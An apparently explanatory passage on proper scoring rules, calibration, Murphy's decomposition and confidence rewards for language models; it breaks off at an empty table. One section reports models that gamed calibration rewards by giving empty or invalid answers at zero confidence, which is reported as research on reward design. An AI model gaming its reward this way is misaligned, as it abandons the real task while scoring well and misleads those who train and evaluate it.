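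Over ten independent days of this kind, the forecaster who always says 90% has the better score if it rains on nine or ten of them, which has a probability of 15%. The two forecasters tie if it rains on eight. Over a hundred days, the probability that the worse forecaster is ahead falls to about 1%.

The incentive also depends on what forecasters want. Border states the result for a risk-neutral forecaster, who cares only about the expected penalty. A prize for the best score can encourage exaggeration even when the scoring rule is strictly proper. In a one-day contest against a rival who says 70%, someone who also believes 70% would tie by saying so, but would win with probability 0.7 by saying 90%.

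### Estimating probabilities by minimizing a score

The same property makes scoring rules useful for fitting models. Suppose a model receives some information x about each case, such as the air pressure, and returns a forecast s(x). Its mean penalty over the whole population is an average of the expected penalties for each value of x. Under a strictly proper rule, each of these is at its smallest only when s(x) equals P(Y = 1 | x), the true frequency of the event among cases with that information. Waghmare and Ziegel show that this holds for every joint distribution of information and outcomes exactly when the rule is strictly proper. The model can therefore be trained on outcomes of 0 and 1, without known probabilities.

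With real data, one can estimate probabilities by minimizing the average penalty over a sample. If the event occurred in k of n cases with the same information, a forecast of k/n for those cases minimizes both squared error and cross-entropy, as in Brier's example, where the best constant forecast was 30%. Minimizing cross-entropy is the same as maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the observed outcomes the highest probability. Parry and colleagues note that estimates from other proper rules typically also approach the truth as the sample grows, though they may need more data to reach the same precision.

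All this assumes that the model can express the true conditional probabilities. A model with limited information can still meet this assumption. In the invented climate of the previous section, a model that sees only the barometer but can choose any forecast for each reading would learn the barometer forecaster's calibrated forecasts of 70% and 20%.

Restricting the shape of the model is more harmful. For example, it might rain on 10%, 10% and 70% of days at three equally common levels of humidity. A model whose forecasts must rise by equal steps from one level to the next cannot match all three frequencies, even with unlimited data.

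| Humidity | True frequency of rain | Best fit by squared error | Best fit by cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Medium | 10% | 30% | 32% |
| High | 70% | 60% | 58% |

Each fit has the smallest average divergence from the true frequencies that the model can achieve, but the two rules measure divergence differently, so their forecasts differ. Neither set of forecasts is calibrated. The squared-error fit forecasts a 0% chance of rain for days on which it rains one time in ten, a forecast that would receive an infinite penalty under cross-entropy.

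A very flexible model avoids this problem but can overfit when data are limited. If no two cases in the sample share the same information, each group has n = 1, and k/n is either 0 or 1. The model can then get a perfect score on the sample by assigning 100% to every event that happened and 0% to every one that did not, whatever the true probabilities were.

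## Cross-entropy and squared error compared

Cross-entropy and squared error are both strictly proper, but like other proper rules they can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Bickel (2007) notes in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that they agree on any single yes-or-no event, because both give the better score to whoever assigned the actual outcome the higher probability. They can disagree only in averages over several events, where the ranking depends on how much more each rule penalizes one mistake than another.

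### Penalties near 0 and 1

The rules differ most for confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

| Forecast for an event that happens | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.605 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.210 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

Squared error never exceeds 1, so lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.01% adds almost nothing to the penalty if the event occurs. Under cross-entropy, the same change doubles the penalty, which has no upper limit.

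Cross-entropy and squared error differ because of their threshold weights w(t) from the previous section. Squared error gives every decision threshold t a weight of 2. Cross-entropy gives it a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 101 at 1% or 99%, and about 10,000 at 0.01%. If the event happens, the penalty for a forecast s is the integral of w(t)(1 − t) from s to 1. For cross-entropy the integrand is 1/t, so the penalty is −ln(s), which grows without limit as s approaches 0.

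Cross-entropy is therefore much more sensitive to errors about rare events. Forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds 0.000081 to the expected squared error, the same as forecasting 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. The first error adds 0.0141 to the expected cross-entropy, 87 times as much as the second, which adds 0.00016.

### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose that 99 out of 100 events happen. Forecaster A said 99.99% every time, and forecaster B said 95%.

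| | A (99.99%) | B (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error if the event happens | 0.00000001 | 0.0025 |
| Squared error if it does not | 0.9998 | 0.9025 |
| **Average squared error** | **0.0100** | **0.0115** |
| Cross-entropy if the event happens | 0.0001 | 0.0513 |
| Cross-entropy if it does not | 9.2103 | 2.9957 |
| **Average cross-entropy** | **0.0922** | **0.0807** |

A has the better squared error overall, but B has the better cross-entropy. Under both rules, A scores slightly better than B on 99 events and worse on one surprising event. A's total squared error is 0.25 lower than B's on the 99 events and 0.10 higher on the surprising event. A's total cross-entropy is 5.1 lower on the 99 events and 6.2 higher on the surprising event.

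Neither forecaster matched the observed frequency of 99%, and which of them was more useful depends on the decision. For people with thresholds between 95% and 99%, A's forecasts led to the better choice, because the event was frequent enough to justify acting and B's forecasts implied that it wasn't. For people with thresholds between 99% and 99.99%, B's forecasts led to the better choice. The first range is about four times as wide as the second, so A scores better if all thresholds count equally. But the cross-entropy weight rises from 21 at 95% to 101 at 99% and 10,001 at 99.99%, which is enough for B to score better under cross-entropy. An engineer who needs parts to be at least 99.9% reliable should prefer B, although B's forecasts are further from 99%.

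In practice, the two rules often produce similar rankings. Bickel examined five years of exams at Stanford University, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers per question. The rank correlation between students' total scores under the two rules was 0.991, though for individual questions it went as low as 0.906. He also cites a 1970 experiment in which 72 people forecast stock prices and the correlation was only 0.864, even after averaging over ten sessions.

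### What one surprise does to an average

The result of the example depends on a single event. If all 100 events had happened, A would have scored better than B under both rules, with an average cross-entropy of 0.0001 against B's 0.0513. The one event that did not happen adds 0.092 to A's average. If A had said 99.999999%, that event would have added 0.184, and if A had said 100%, A's average would have been infinite regardless of the number of other events. Under squared error, one event in 100 can never add more than 0.01 to the average.

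This affects how much data a comparison needs. Suppose the events are independent and each really has a 99% chance of happening. The chance that all of 100 events happen is then 37%. The table shows the expected difference between the two forecasters' averages and how much that difference varies between sets of 100 events.

| A's average minus B's | Expected value | Standard deviation for 100 events |
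|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.0015 | 0.0010 |
| Cross-entropy | +0.0115 | 0.062 |

We would need about 175 events with squared error, and about 12,000 with cross-entropy, for the expected difference to be twice its standard deviation. B's lead in cross-entropy after 100 events is therefore weak evidence that B is better by that measure.

Most of this noise comes from A's overconfidence. For a forecaster who states the true probability p, the variance of the cross-entropy on one event is p(1 − p)[ln(p/(1 − p))]². This never exceeds about 0.44, because the larger penalties for more extreme forecasts become rare enough to offset their size. The bound does not hold for an overconfident forecaster, because surprises come more often than the forecasts imply.

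### Likelihood and locality

The statistician I. J. Good made an early case for logarithmic scoring in *Rational Decisions*, a 1951 lecture. He suggested a method for encouraging people to estimate probabilities accurately and mentioned a connection with information theory, in which −ln(s) measures the information gained when an event of probability s happens. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so a forecaster's total cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole record of outcomes. The difference between two forecasters' totals is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, which measures how far the record should shift our opinion from one to the other.

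In the example, B gave the record a probability about 3.1 times as high as A did. An observer who initially thought A and B equally likely to be stating the true probabilities should now favour B by about 3 to 1. Bickel points out that only the logarithmic rule is consistent with this kind of updating.

This is a strong argument if one of the forecasters may be exactly right. But if both are wrong, as the 99% frequency suggests here, the Bayes factor favours the one with the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. That is one of many measures of closeness, and the engineer and someone with a threshold of 97% have good reason to use different ones.

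Another argument concerns locality. A rule is local if the penalty depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Cross-entropy is local, but squared error summed over all the outcomes also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. Suppose it rains, and one forecaster had given rain, snow and dry weather probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, while another had given them 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%. The first gave rain the higher probability but has the worse summed squared error, 0.50 against 0.45. Bickel remarks that students would probably find such a result unfair in an exam.

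With three or more outcomes, cross-entropy is essentially the only proper rule that is local, meaning that the penalty f(q) depends only on the probability q forecast for the outcome that occurs. If honest forecasts minimize the expected penalty, moving a little probability from one outcome to another cannot reduce it, so p f′(p) must be the same for every outcome, where p is the outcome's probability. With three outcomes, any two probabilities that add up to less than 1 can occur in the same forecast, so p f′(p) must be constant and f(p) must be a multiple of −ln(p) plus a constant. With two outcomes, the condition only links p to 1 − p, and many functions satisfy it, including (1 − p)².

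For yes-or-no events, a forecast is a single number and every rule is local, so locality gives no reason to prefer cross-entropy. Bickel credits the uniqueness result to Shuford and colleagues (1966), and McCutcheon shows in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* that the result holds even if f is not differentiable.

Bernardo (1979) explains in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* why a scientist might want such a rule. Scientists designing an experiment usually have no clear idea how useful its results will be, so they may choose the design with the highest expected information instead. Bernardo shows that this amounts to maximizing expected utility when the decision is which probability distribution to report and the utility function satisfies a reasonable constraint called locality.

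This makes sense for pure inference, where all that matters is how much probability a report gave to the truth. It is less convincing when some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecast that put its remaining probability on 19 and 21 is better for most purposes than one that put it on 5 and 35, but a local rule ignores the difference. Meteorologists evidently care about it, since their most popular rule for numerical quantities, according to Waghmare and Ziegel, is the continuous ranked probability score, which isn't local. It adds up the squared errors for the events "at most x degrees" over all values of x.

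The uniqueness also depends on defining locality strictly. Parry and colleagues let the penalty depend on the slope and curvature of the forecast density at the observed value, and find a large class of other proper rules.

### Selten's case for squared error

The economist Reinhard Selten wanted a way to compare how well competing theories predict the results of experiments. Selten (1998) shows in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* that only squared error and its rescaled versions satisfy four conditions:

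- Relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the score.
- Adding an outcome that has forecast probability zero and doesn't occur makes no difference.
- The rule is strictly proper.
- The expected loss from stating s when the truth is p equals the expected loss from stating p when the truth is s.

Selten calls the last condition neutrality. If one of two theories is true, the false one should receive the same penalty whichever of the two it is. Cross-entropy meets the other three conditions but not this one. Savage's result, mentioned earlier, shows that neutrality and propriety are enough to single out squared error for yes-or-no events.

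How desirable neutrality is depends on the forecasts. Suppose one theory gives an accident a probability of 0 and another gives it 1%. Under squared error, the false theory's expected loss exceeds the true theory's by 0.0001, whichever theory is true. But if the probability is 1%, people who rely on the first theory will take no precautions, whereas if the accident is impossible, people who rely on the second will only waste a little money on them. Under cross-entropy, the difference is infinite in the first case and about 0.01 in the second. Most insurers would agree that the first mistake is worse, though perhaps not infinitely worse.

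Selten also objects that the logarithmic rule is too sensitive to tiny differences between small probabilities, and that it gives an infinite penalty to a theory that assigns probability zero to something that happens. The second objection seems right when the zero is a rounded number or the observation may be a recording error. A single wrong entry in a large dataset should not rule out a theory that predicts everything else well. The objection has less force when a forecaster deliberately says 0% and people rely on it.

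One compromise is to replace every forecast below 1% with 1% and every forecast above 99% with 99%, so that cross-entropy can't exceed 4.605. The rule remains proper, though it no longer rewards forecasters for distinguishing 0.5% from 0.01%. Capping the penalty at 4.605 instead would make the rule improper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% would expect a penalty of 0.056 for saying so and only 0.046 for saying 0%.

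*Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) compares the rules by how well they reward forecasters for gathering information when the expected payment for honesty has to stay within fixed bounds. If forecasters learn about a coin of unknown bias by tossing it repeatedly, the logarithmic rule is optimal in the long run. Another toss changes the forecast less near 0 and 1, with a variance proportional to p(1 − p), and the logarithmic rule's weight of 1/(p(1 − p)) compensates. If the only assumption is that forecasts change less and less as information accumulates, squared error is optimal.

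### The two rules as training losses

Most classifiers that give probabilities for yes-or-no questions compute an unrestricted number z and convert it into a forecast with the sigmoid function, s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training changes z in proportion to the slope of the penalty. The slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), and multiplying this by the slope of each penalty with respect to s gives

- s − y for cross-entropy, and
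- 2(s − y)s(1 − s) for squared error.

| Forecast for an event that happens | Slope for cross-entropy | Slope for squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 10% | −0.90 | −0.16 |
| 1% | −0.99 | −0.020 |
| 0.01% | −1.00 | −0.0002 |

A confident mistake produces the largest correction under cross-entropy but almost none under squared error, because the sigmoid is nearly flat when the model is confident. A model trained with squared error may therefore take a very long time to recover if it starts out confidently wrong. But one mislabelled example also has little influence if the model is confident of the right answer, whereas under cross-entropy that example causes a nearly maximal correction.

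Neither loss is always better in practice. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained one classifier with each loss to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. On questions like those used in training, both classifiers had a squared error of 0.22, even though only one had been trained to minimize it. On other kinds of questions, the one trained with cross-entropy had the lower squared error (0.27 against 0.32). In a repeat of the experiment with mathematics problems, the two again tied on familiar questions, but the one trained with squared error did better on unfamiliar ones (0.28 against 0.34).

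### Why language models can be calibrated on words and not on their stated confidence

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The penalty is the cross-entropy of the token that follows. If tokens that a model gave a 70% probability appeared only 60% of the time, lowering those forecasts to 60% would reduce the average penalty on them by 0.023. Training tends to make such simple improvements, so pretrained models usually have well-calibrated token probabilities on text similar to their training data.

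However, a token's probability isn't always the probability that an answer is right. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the token "B" is the model's probability for answer B. But the answer to an open-ended question can take many forms, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations this way on open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated in this sense when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters.

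One proposed explanation is based on a theorem. A model is calibrated on grouped answers exactly when no adjustment of a certain simple kind, such as "whenever the largest group has 70% of the probability, make all its answers less likely", would lower its cross-entropy. The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that a model learns these adjustments during pretraining if they are easy to learn, and they are easy only if the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing.

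This fits what happened when the pretrained models reasoned step by step about mathematics problems, where they can't easily tell in advance what answer they will reach. The models were poorly calibrated and underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

When a model writes "I am 90% sure", the number is part of the text it has learned to predict. Pretraining teaches the model how likely an author is to write "90%" at that point, but doesn't penalize the gap between 90% and how often such answers are right. Suppose that people who write "90%" in the training text are right 70% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly has calibrated token probabilities for the number, but its stated confidence may still be 20 points too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites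 earlier work that found stated confidence prone to overconfidence and suggested imitation of people as a possible reason.

Models seem to have useful information about their own errors. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma, an open model from Google, just after it answered. This activity explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what six summaries of the token probabilities combined could explain. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training for calibration turned most of a model's confident errors into errors with low stated confidence, apparently by making better use of a signal the pretrained model already had.

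Calibration also depends on how a model is asked for its confidence. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), models that gave a probability distribution over possible answers were much better calibrated than models that stated one confidence for one answer. It is less clear whether token probabilities or stated confidence are better calibrated in general. Earlier studies found conflicting results, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are the same.

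### What later training does

After pretraining, developers usually train models further to follow instructions and solve problems. Some of this training still minimizes cross-entropy on examples of good answers. Other methods reward answers that people prefer or that a checker marks as correct, and these rewards are generally not proper scores.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which developers had also trained on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Across their experiments, models with this last kind of training were often miscalibrated, and typically overconfident.

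Reinforcement learning for reasoning often uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing then never scores worse than admitting ignorance, and stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, which made many questions hard or impossible to answer reliably.

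After this training, the model stated a confidence of 90 to 100% for almost every answer, right or wrong. Its binned calibration error on HotpotQA still fell, from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, closer to the stated confidence. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In this experiment, the claim that this kind of training harms calibration therefore holds only for the unfamiliar questions. On one of the six sets, where all the models got about 90% right, the constant high confidence even looked well calibrated, like the forecasts of the base-rate forecaster who says 45% every day.

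The average probability of the tokens in the final answer was also poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.36 on HotpotQA, because the model usually reaches its answer during its reasoning and then repeats it with probability close to 1.

### Rewards that combine correctness with a score

Propriety depends on the forecaster being unable to influence the event. This condition fails when a model is rewarded with a proper score for its stated confidence, because the model chooses the answer whose correctness it forecasts. Under either rule, the model can get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. Damani and colleagues observed this when they rewarded a model only for low squared error. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero while its squared error and calibration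 error were both perfect.

They therefore add a reward for correctness. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

Stating a different confidence doesn't change c, so for any answer the model still does best to state the true probability p that the answer is correct. Its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², where p(1 − p) is the entropy of squared error. This rises with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct.

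With cross-entropy in place of squared error, the expected reward at honest confidence is

p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Probability that the answer is correct | Expected reward with squared error | Expected reward with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

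In the cross-entropy version, the slope of the expected reward is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), so the expected reward falls from zero until p reaches 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, and doesn't return to zero until p is about 65%. A model with a 60% chance of answering correctly therefore gets a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

A larger reward for correctness reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. If a correct answer earns λ instead of 1, the expected reward still falls as p rises from 0 to 1/(1 + e^λ), which is about 0.7% for λ = 5. Because squared error is bounded, it avoids the problem if the correctness reward is large enough. With λ = 0.5, the expected reward is p² − 0.5p, which is negative for every p between 0 and 50%.

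Damani and colleagues tested both versions on a simple guessing game, in which a model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next one. The model could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With cross-entropy in the reward, it learned to do this almost every time, so its accuracy was 0%. With squared error, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. Because 34% is far below 65%, the invalid answer was the better choice under the cross-entropy reward.

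On HotpotQA, the model trained with cross-entropy didn't collapse in this way.

| Training reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Binned calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other questions | Binned calibration error on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
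| Correctness and cross-entropy | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

The theory shows which strategy is best, but not whether training will find it. Damani and colleagues suspect that this depends on the data and the size of the model. The guessing game explicitly offered an invalid answer, which may have made the strategy easier to find. Since squared error also did slightly better on HotpotQA, there is little reason to risk using cross-entropy.

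The models also had to analyze their uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the analysis, the model trained with squared error had a calibration error of 0.09 on HotpotQA, while adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34. The gains from training with squared error carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the calibration error was still 0.21 and the model's confidences in incompatible answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

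## How an average score splits into calibration and information

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for being calibrated and for telling rainy days from dry ones. The average score doesn't show how well they did at each. In 1973 Allan Murphy found a way to separate the two for squared error.

### Murphy's split

Suppose a forecaster says 80% on 50 days, 35 of them rainy, and 20% on another 50 days, 15 of them rainy. The observed frequencies are 70% and 30%, and the base rate is 50%.

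The first step is to take all the days with the same forecast s. Let f be the observed frequency of rain on those days. A fraction f of them have a squared error of (1 − s)², and the rest have s², so the average is

f(1 − s)² + (1 − f)s² = (s − f)² + f(1 − f).

This is the earlier formula for the expected penalty, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. Averaging over all the days gives the two-part form:

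average squared error = average of (s − f)² + average of f(1 − f).

The first part is the calibration term, which is zero only if every forecast matches the observed frequency. The second part is the refinement term, which is the score the forecaster would have received by forecasting the observed frequency f instead of s. Lower values of it are better. In the example, the calibration term is 0.01 and the refinement term is 0.21.

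The second step compares the refinement term with the score of someone who always states the base rate b. Because f averages to b over all the days, the average of (f − b)² is the average of f² minus b². The refinement term therefore equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (f − b)², which gives Murphy's three-part form:

average squared error = average of (s − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The three parts are calibration, resolution and uncertainty. For the 100 days,

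0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

We can check this directly from the squared errors. The outcome the forecaster favoured happened on 70 days, with a squared error of 0.04 each, and did not happen on the other 30, with a squared error of 0.64 each. The total is 2.8 + 19.2 = 22, or 0.22 per day.

Compared with always saying 50%, this forecaster gained 0.04 by telling the days apart and lost 0.01 by exaggerating the difference between them. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as "useful" if its score is below the uncertainty term, which requires resolution to exceed calibration error. If the forecaster had said 95% and 5% on the same days, resolution would still be 0.04, but calibration error would be 0.0625 and the score 0.2725, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

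Meteorologists call the calibration term "reliability", although a higher value means less reliable forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel call the first two terms "miscalibration" and "discrimination", and describe the uncertainty term as a measure of how difficult the forecasting problem is. The uncertainty term measures difficulty only for someone who knows nothing but the base rate. In the earlier example, where it rains only on odd days, the term is 0.25, yet someone who knows the date can forecast perfectly.

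### The same split for every proper rule

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the split to every strictly proper rule and any finite number of outcomes. DeGroot and Fienberg had derived a similar result for yes-or-no events. Bröcker's argument uses the expected penalty R, the entropy H and the divergence d, which is the extra penalty for stating the wrong probability.

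On days with forecast s, the expected penalty is R(s, eta(s)), which by definition equals d(s, eta(s)) + H(eta(s)). Averaging over all forecasts gives

expected score = average of d(s, eta(s)) + average of H(eta(s)).

These are again calibration and refinement. To get three parts, consider someone who always states the base rate b. Their expected penalty on the same days is R(b, eta(s)). This is linear in eta(s), which averages to b, so their overall expected penalty is H(b). It also equals the average of d(b, eta(s)) plus the average of H(eta(s)). Substituting for the refinement term gives

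expected score = average of d(s, eta(s)) − average of d(b, eta(s)) + H(b).

With squared error, the divergences are squared distances, and this gives Murphy's formula. With cross-entropy, the calibration term is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra penalty for saying s when the event has frequency eta(s). In the 100-day example, the calibration term is 0.028 for both forecasts. The resolution is 0.082 and the uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.693, so the average cross-entropy is 0.028 − 0.082 + 0.693 = 0.639.

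### A lower score with worse calibration

The table compares the forecaster from the example with two others on the same 100 days. One says 60% on 50 days, of which 30 are rainy, and 40% on the remaining 50, of which 20 are rainy. The other always says 50%.

| Forecasts | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
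| 60% or 40% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster with the lowest squared error is the only one who is not calibrated. A lower Brier score therefore doesn't imply better calibration, because greater resolution can outweigh a calibration error.

Bröcker also describes how to compare the information in two sets of forecasts without choosing a scoring rule. Someone who sees only the 80/20 forecasts can imitate the 60/40 forecaster by saying 60% when the forecast is 80% and 40% when it is 20%, but swapping the two on a randomly chosen quarter of days. It then rains on 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of the days when the imitator says 60%. Bröcker calls the 80/20 forecaster *sufficient* for the 60/40 forecaster, and proves that a sufficient forecaster has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper rule.

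This determines the ranking if both forecasters are calibrated, but not otherwise. Forecasts of 95% and 5% contain the same information as 80% and 20%, yet they score worse than the 60/40 forecasts. In many pairs, neither forecaster is sufficient for the other. The dry-day specialist never has grounds for a forecast above 62.5%, so randomizing cannot reproduce the wet-day specialist's 100%. Similarly, the wet-day specialist cannot reproduce the dry-day specialist's forecasts.

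A lower Brier score does not necessarily mean better calibrated predictions, although even standard reference works sometimes state that it does. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, lists this among five common misreadings in clinical research and argues that potentially misleading statements in the literature sometimes reinforce such mistakes. The usual terminology adds to the confusion. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, classify the Brier score as a "calibration measure", though they explain that it also assesses resolution.

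A model with a lower Brier score on one dataset is not necessarily better than a model with a higher score on another. In simulations for the 2025 preprint of Hoessly's paper, the true risks came from models fitted to an American health survey, in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26.3% smoked. Forecasts of osteoporosis that were 10 percentage points too high had a median score of 0.064, while perfect forecasts of smoking had 0.168. The uncertainty terms explain most of the difference. They are about 0.065 for osteoporosis and 0.194 for smoking, so the biased osteoporosis forecasts scored hardly better than forecasting the base rate for everyone.

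Such comparisons can be unfair even when the base rates match. In two simulations where the event happened about half the time, noisy forecasts scored 0.179 when the true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, while perfect forecasts scored worse, at 0.200, when the risks were concentrated nearer to 50%.

For the same reason, a good model can score close to the uncertainty term. If everyone's risk is close to the base rate, even perfect forecasts have little resolution. In simulated samples of 300 cases, with true risks spread evenly between 0 and 20%, perfect forecasts scored worse than forecasting the observed base rate for everyone in 6% of samples. Even a perfect model doesn't score zero when the true probabilities are strictly between 0 and 100%, because its forecasts always have some squared error.

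### Grouping loss

The refinement term itself mixes two things. Some of it comes from the forecaster failing to use available information, and the rest would remain even if they used all of it. Let q be the true frequency of the event among cases that share all the available information, such as air pressure and wind direction. Then

expected squared error = average of (s − eta(s))² + average of (eta(s) − q)² + average of q(1 − q).

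The middle term is the grouping loss mentioned earlier, measured as the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same forecast. In the invented climate of the first section, the barometer forecaster says 70% when the frequency of rain is 90% or 50%, and 20% when the frequency is 30% or 10%. The grouping loss is therefore the average of 0.2² and 0.1², or 0.025.

| Forecaster | Calibration | Grouping loss | Irreducible part | Expected squared error |
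|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer | 0 | 0.025 | 0.16 | 0.185 |
| Weather vane | 0 | 0.065 | 0.16 | 0.225 |
| Base rate | 0 | 0.0875 | 0.16 | 0.2475 |

All three forecasters are calibrated, so their scores differ only because of grouping loss.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive the three-part form for every proper rule and use it to explain what recalibration can do. Recalibration replaces each forecast s with an estimate of eta(s). At best this removes the calibration term, but it can't separate cases that already have the same forecast. Reducing grouping loss requires changing the model so that it keeps more of the information. The last term is irreducible only for a given set of information. If nobody could measure the wind, the barometer forecaster would have no grouping loss, and the whole 0.185 would be irreducible.

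Grouping loss also explains why two different sets of forecasts in Hoessly's preprint had the same median Brier score. The true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One set of forecasts was 10 percentage points too high in every case, and the other was 10 points too high or too low at random, with both capped at 0 and 100%. Both sets had a median score of 0.176, compared with 0.166 for the true probabilities. In the first set, nearly all the extra penalty is calibration error, and subtracting 10 points from each forecast would remove most of it. In the second set, a 50% forecast is calibrated because the true probability is 40% or 60% equally often. All forecasts between 10% and 90% are calibrated for the same reason, so most of the extra penalty is grouping loss.

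We can't measure grouping loss from forecasts and outcomes alone, for the same reason that we can't use them to distinguish the two worlds described by Roth and colleagues. If a clinic tells all its patients that they have a 50% risk and half of them fall ill, the average squared error is 0.25. The grouping loss is zero if every patient's risk was 50%, but 0.16 if half had a 90% risk and half a 10% risk. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) similarly notes that a Brier score of 0.15 could belong to the best possible forecasts or to poor ones.

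Detecting grouping loss requires other information about the cases. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux take cases with similar forecasts, divide them into groups by their features, and compare how often the event happened in each group. If the forecast was 70% and the event happened in 60% of one half of the cases and 80% of the other, the grouping loss at that forecast is at least 0.1², or 0.01. It may be larger, because the true probabilities may also vary within each half. They choose the groups using one part of the data and measure the frequencies on another. They also correct for chance differences between groups and for the spread of forecasts within a bin, both of which would make the estimate too high.

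They applied the method to 15 image classifiers. On 30,000 images showing familiar objects in unusual forms, such as paintings, toys and tattoos, most had substantial grouping loss even after recalibration. One recalibrated model was strongly overconfident about some kinds of image and underconfident about others, although its calibration curve looked fine. On ordinary photographs like those used in training, they found little or no grouping loss. Because the method gives only a lower bound on the loss, this result is weaker evidence than the findings of substantial loss.

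How much grouping loss matters depends on the decision. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove that people who see only the forecast do best to recalibrate it and then apply their usual threshold. Any remaining loss comes from cases whose true probability is on the other side of the threshold from the recalibrated forecast. Suppose the clinic's patients all get a forecast of 50%, but their true risks are either 30% or 70%. If treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 20%, all of them should have it, and the grouping loss does no harm. If the threshold is 40%, a doctor who relies on the forecast will needlessly treat everyone in the 30% group, and recalibration can't prevent it.

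### Estimating the parts by isotonic regression

Murphy's formula works well when forecasters use a few round numbers. But many models never give the same forecast twice, so each observed frequency f comes from a single case and is either 0 or 1. The calibration term then equals the entire score, and the resolution equals the uncertainty, however good or bad the forecasts are. One can group similar forecasts into bins, but the results depend on the choice of bins.

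Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, propose letting the data determine the groups. They assume only that the event becomes no less frequent as the forecast rises. Isotonic regression then finds the non-decreasing sequence of frequencies that best fits the outcomes. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this sequence. It starts with the outcomes in order of forecast, and whenever a value is lower than the one before it, replaces both with the average of all the outcomes pooled so far in the two groups. It repeats this until no value is lower than the one before it.

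| Forecast | Outcome | After the first pooling | After the second pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
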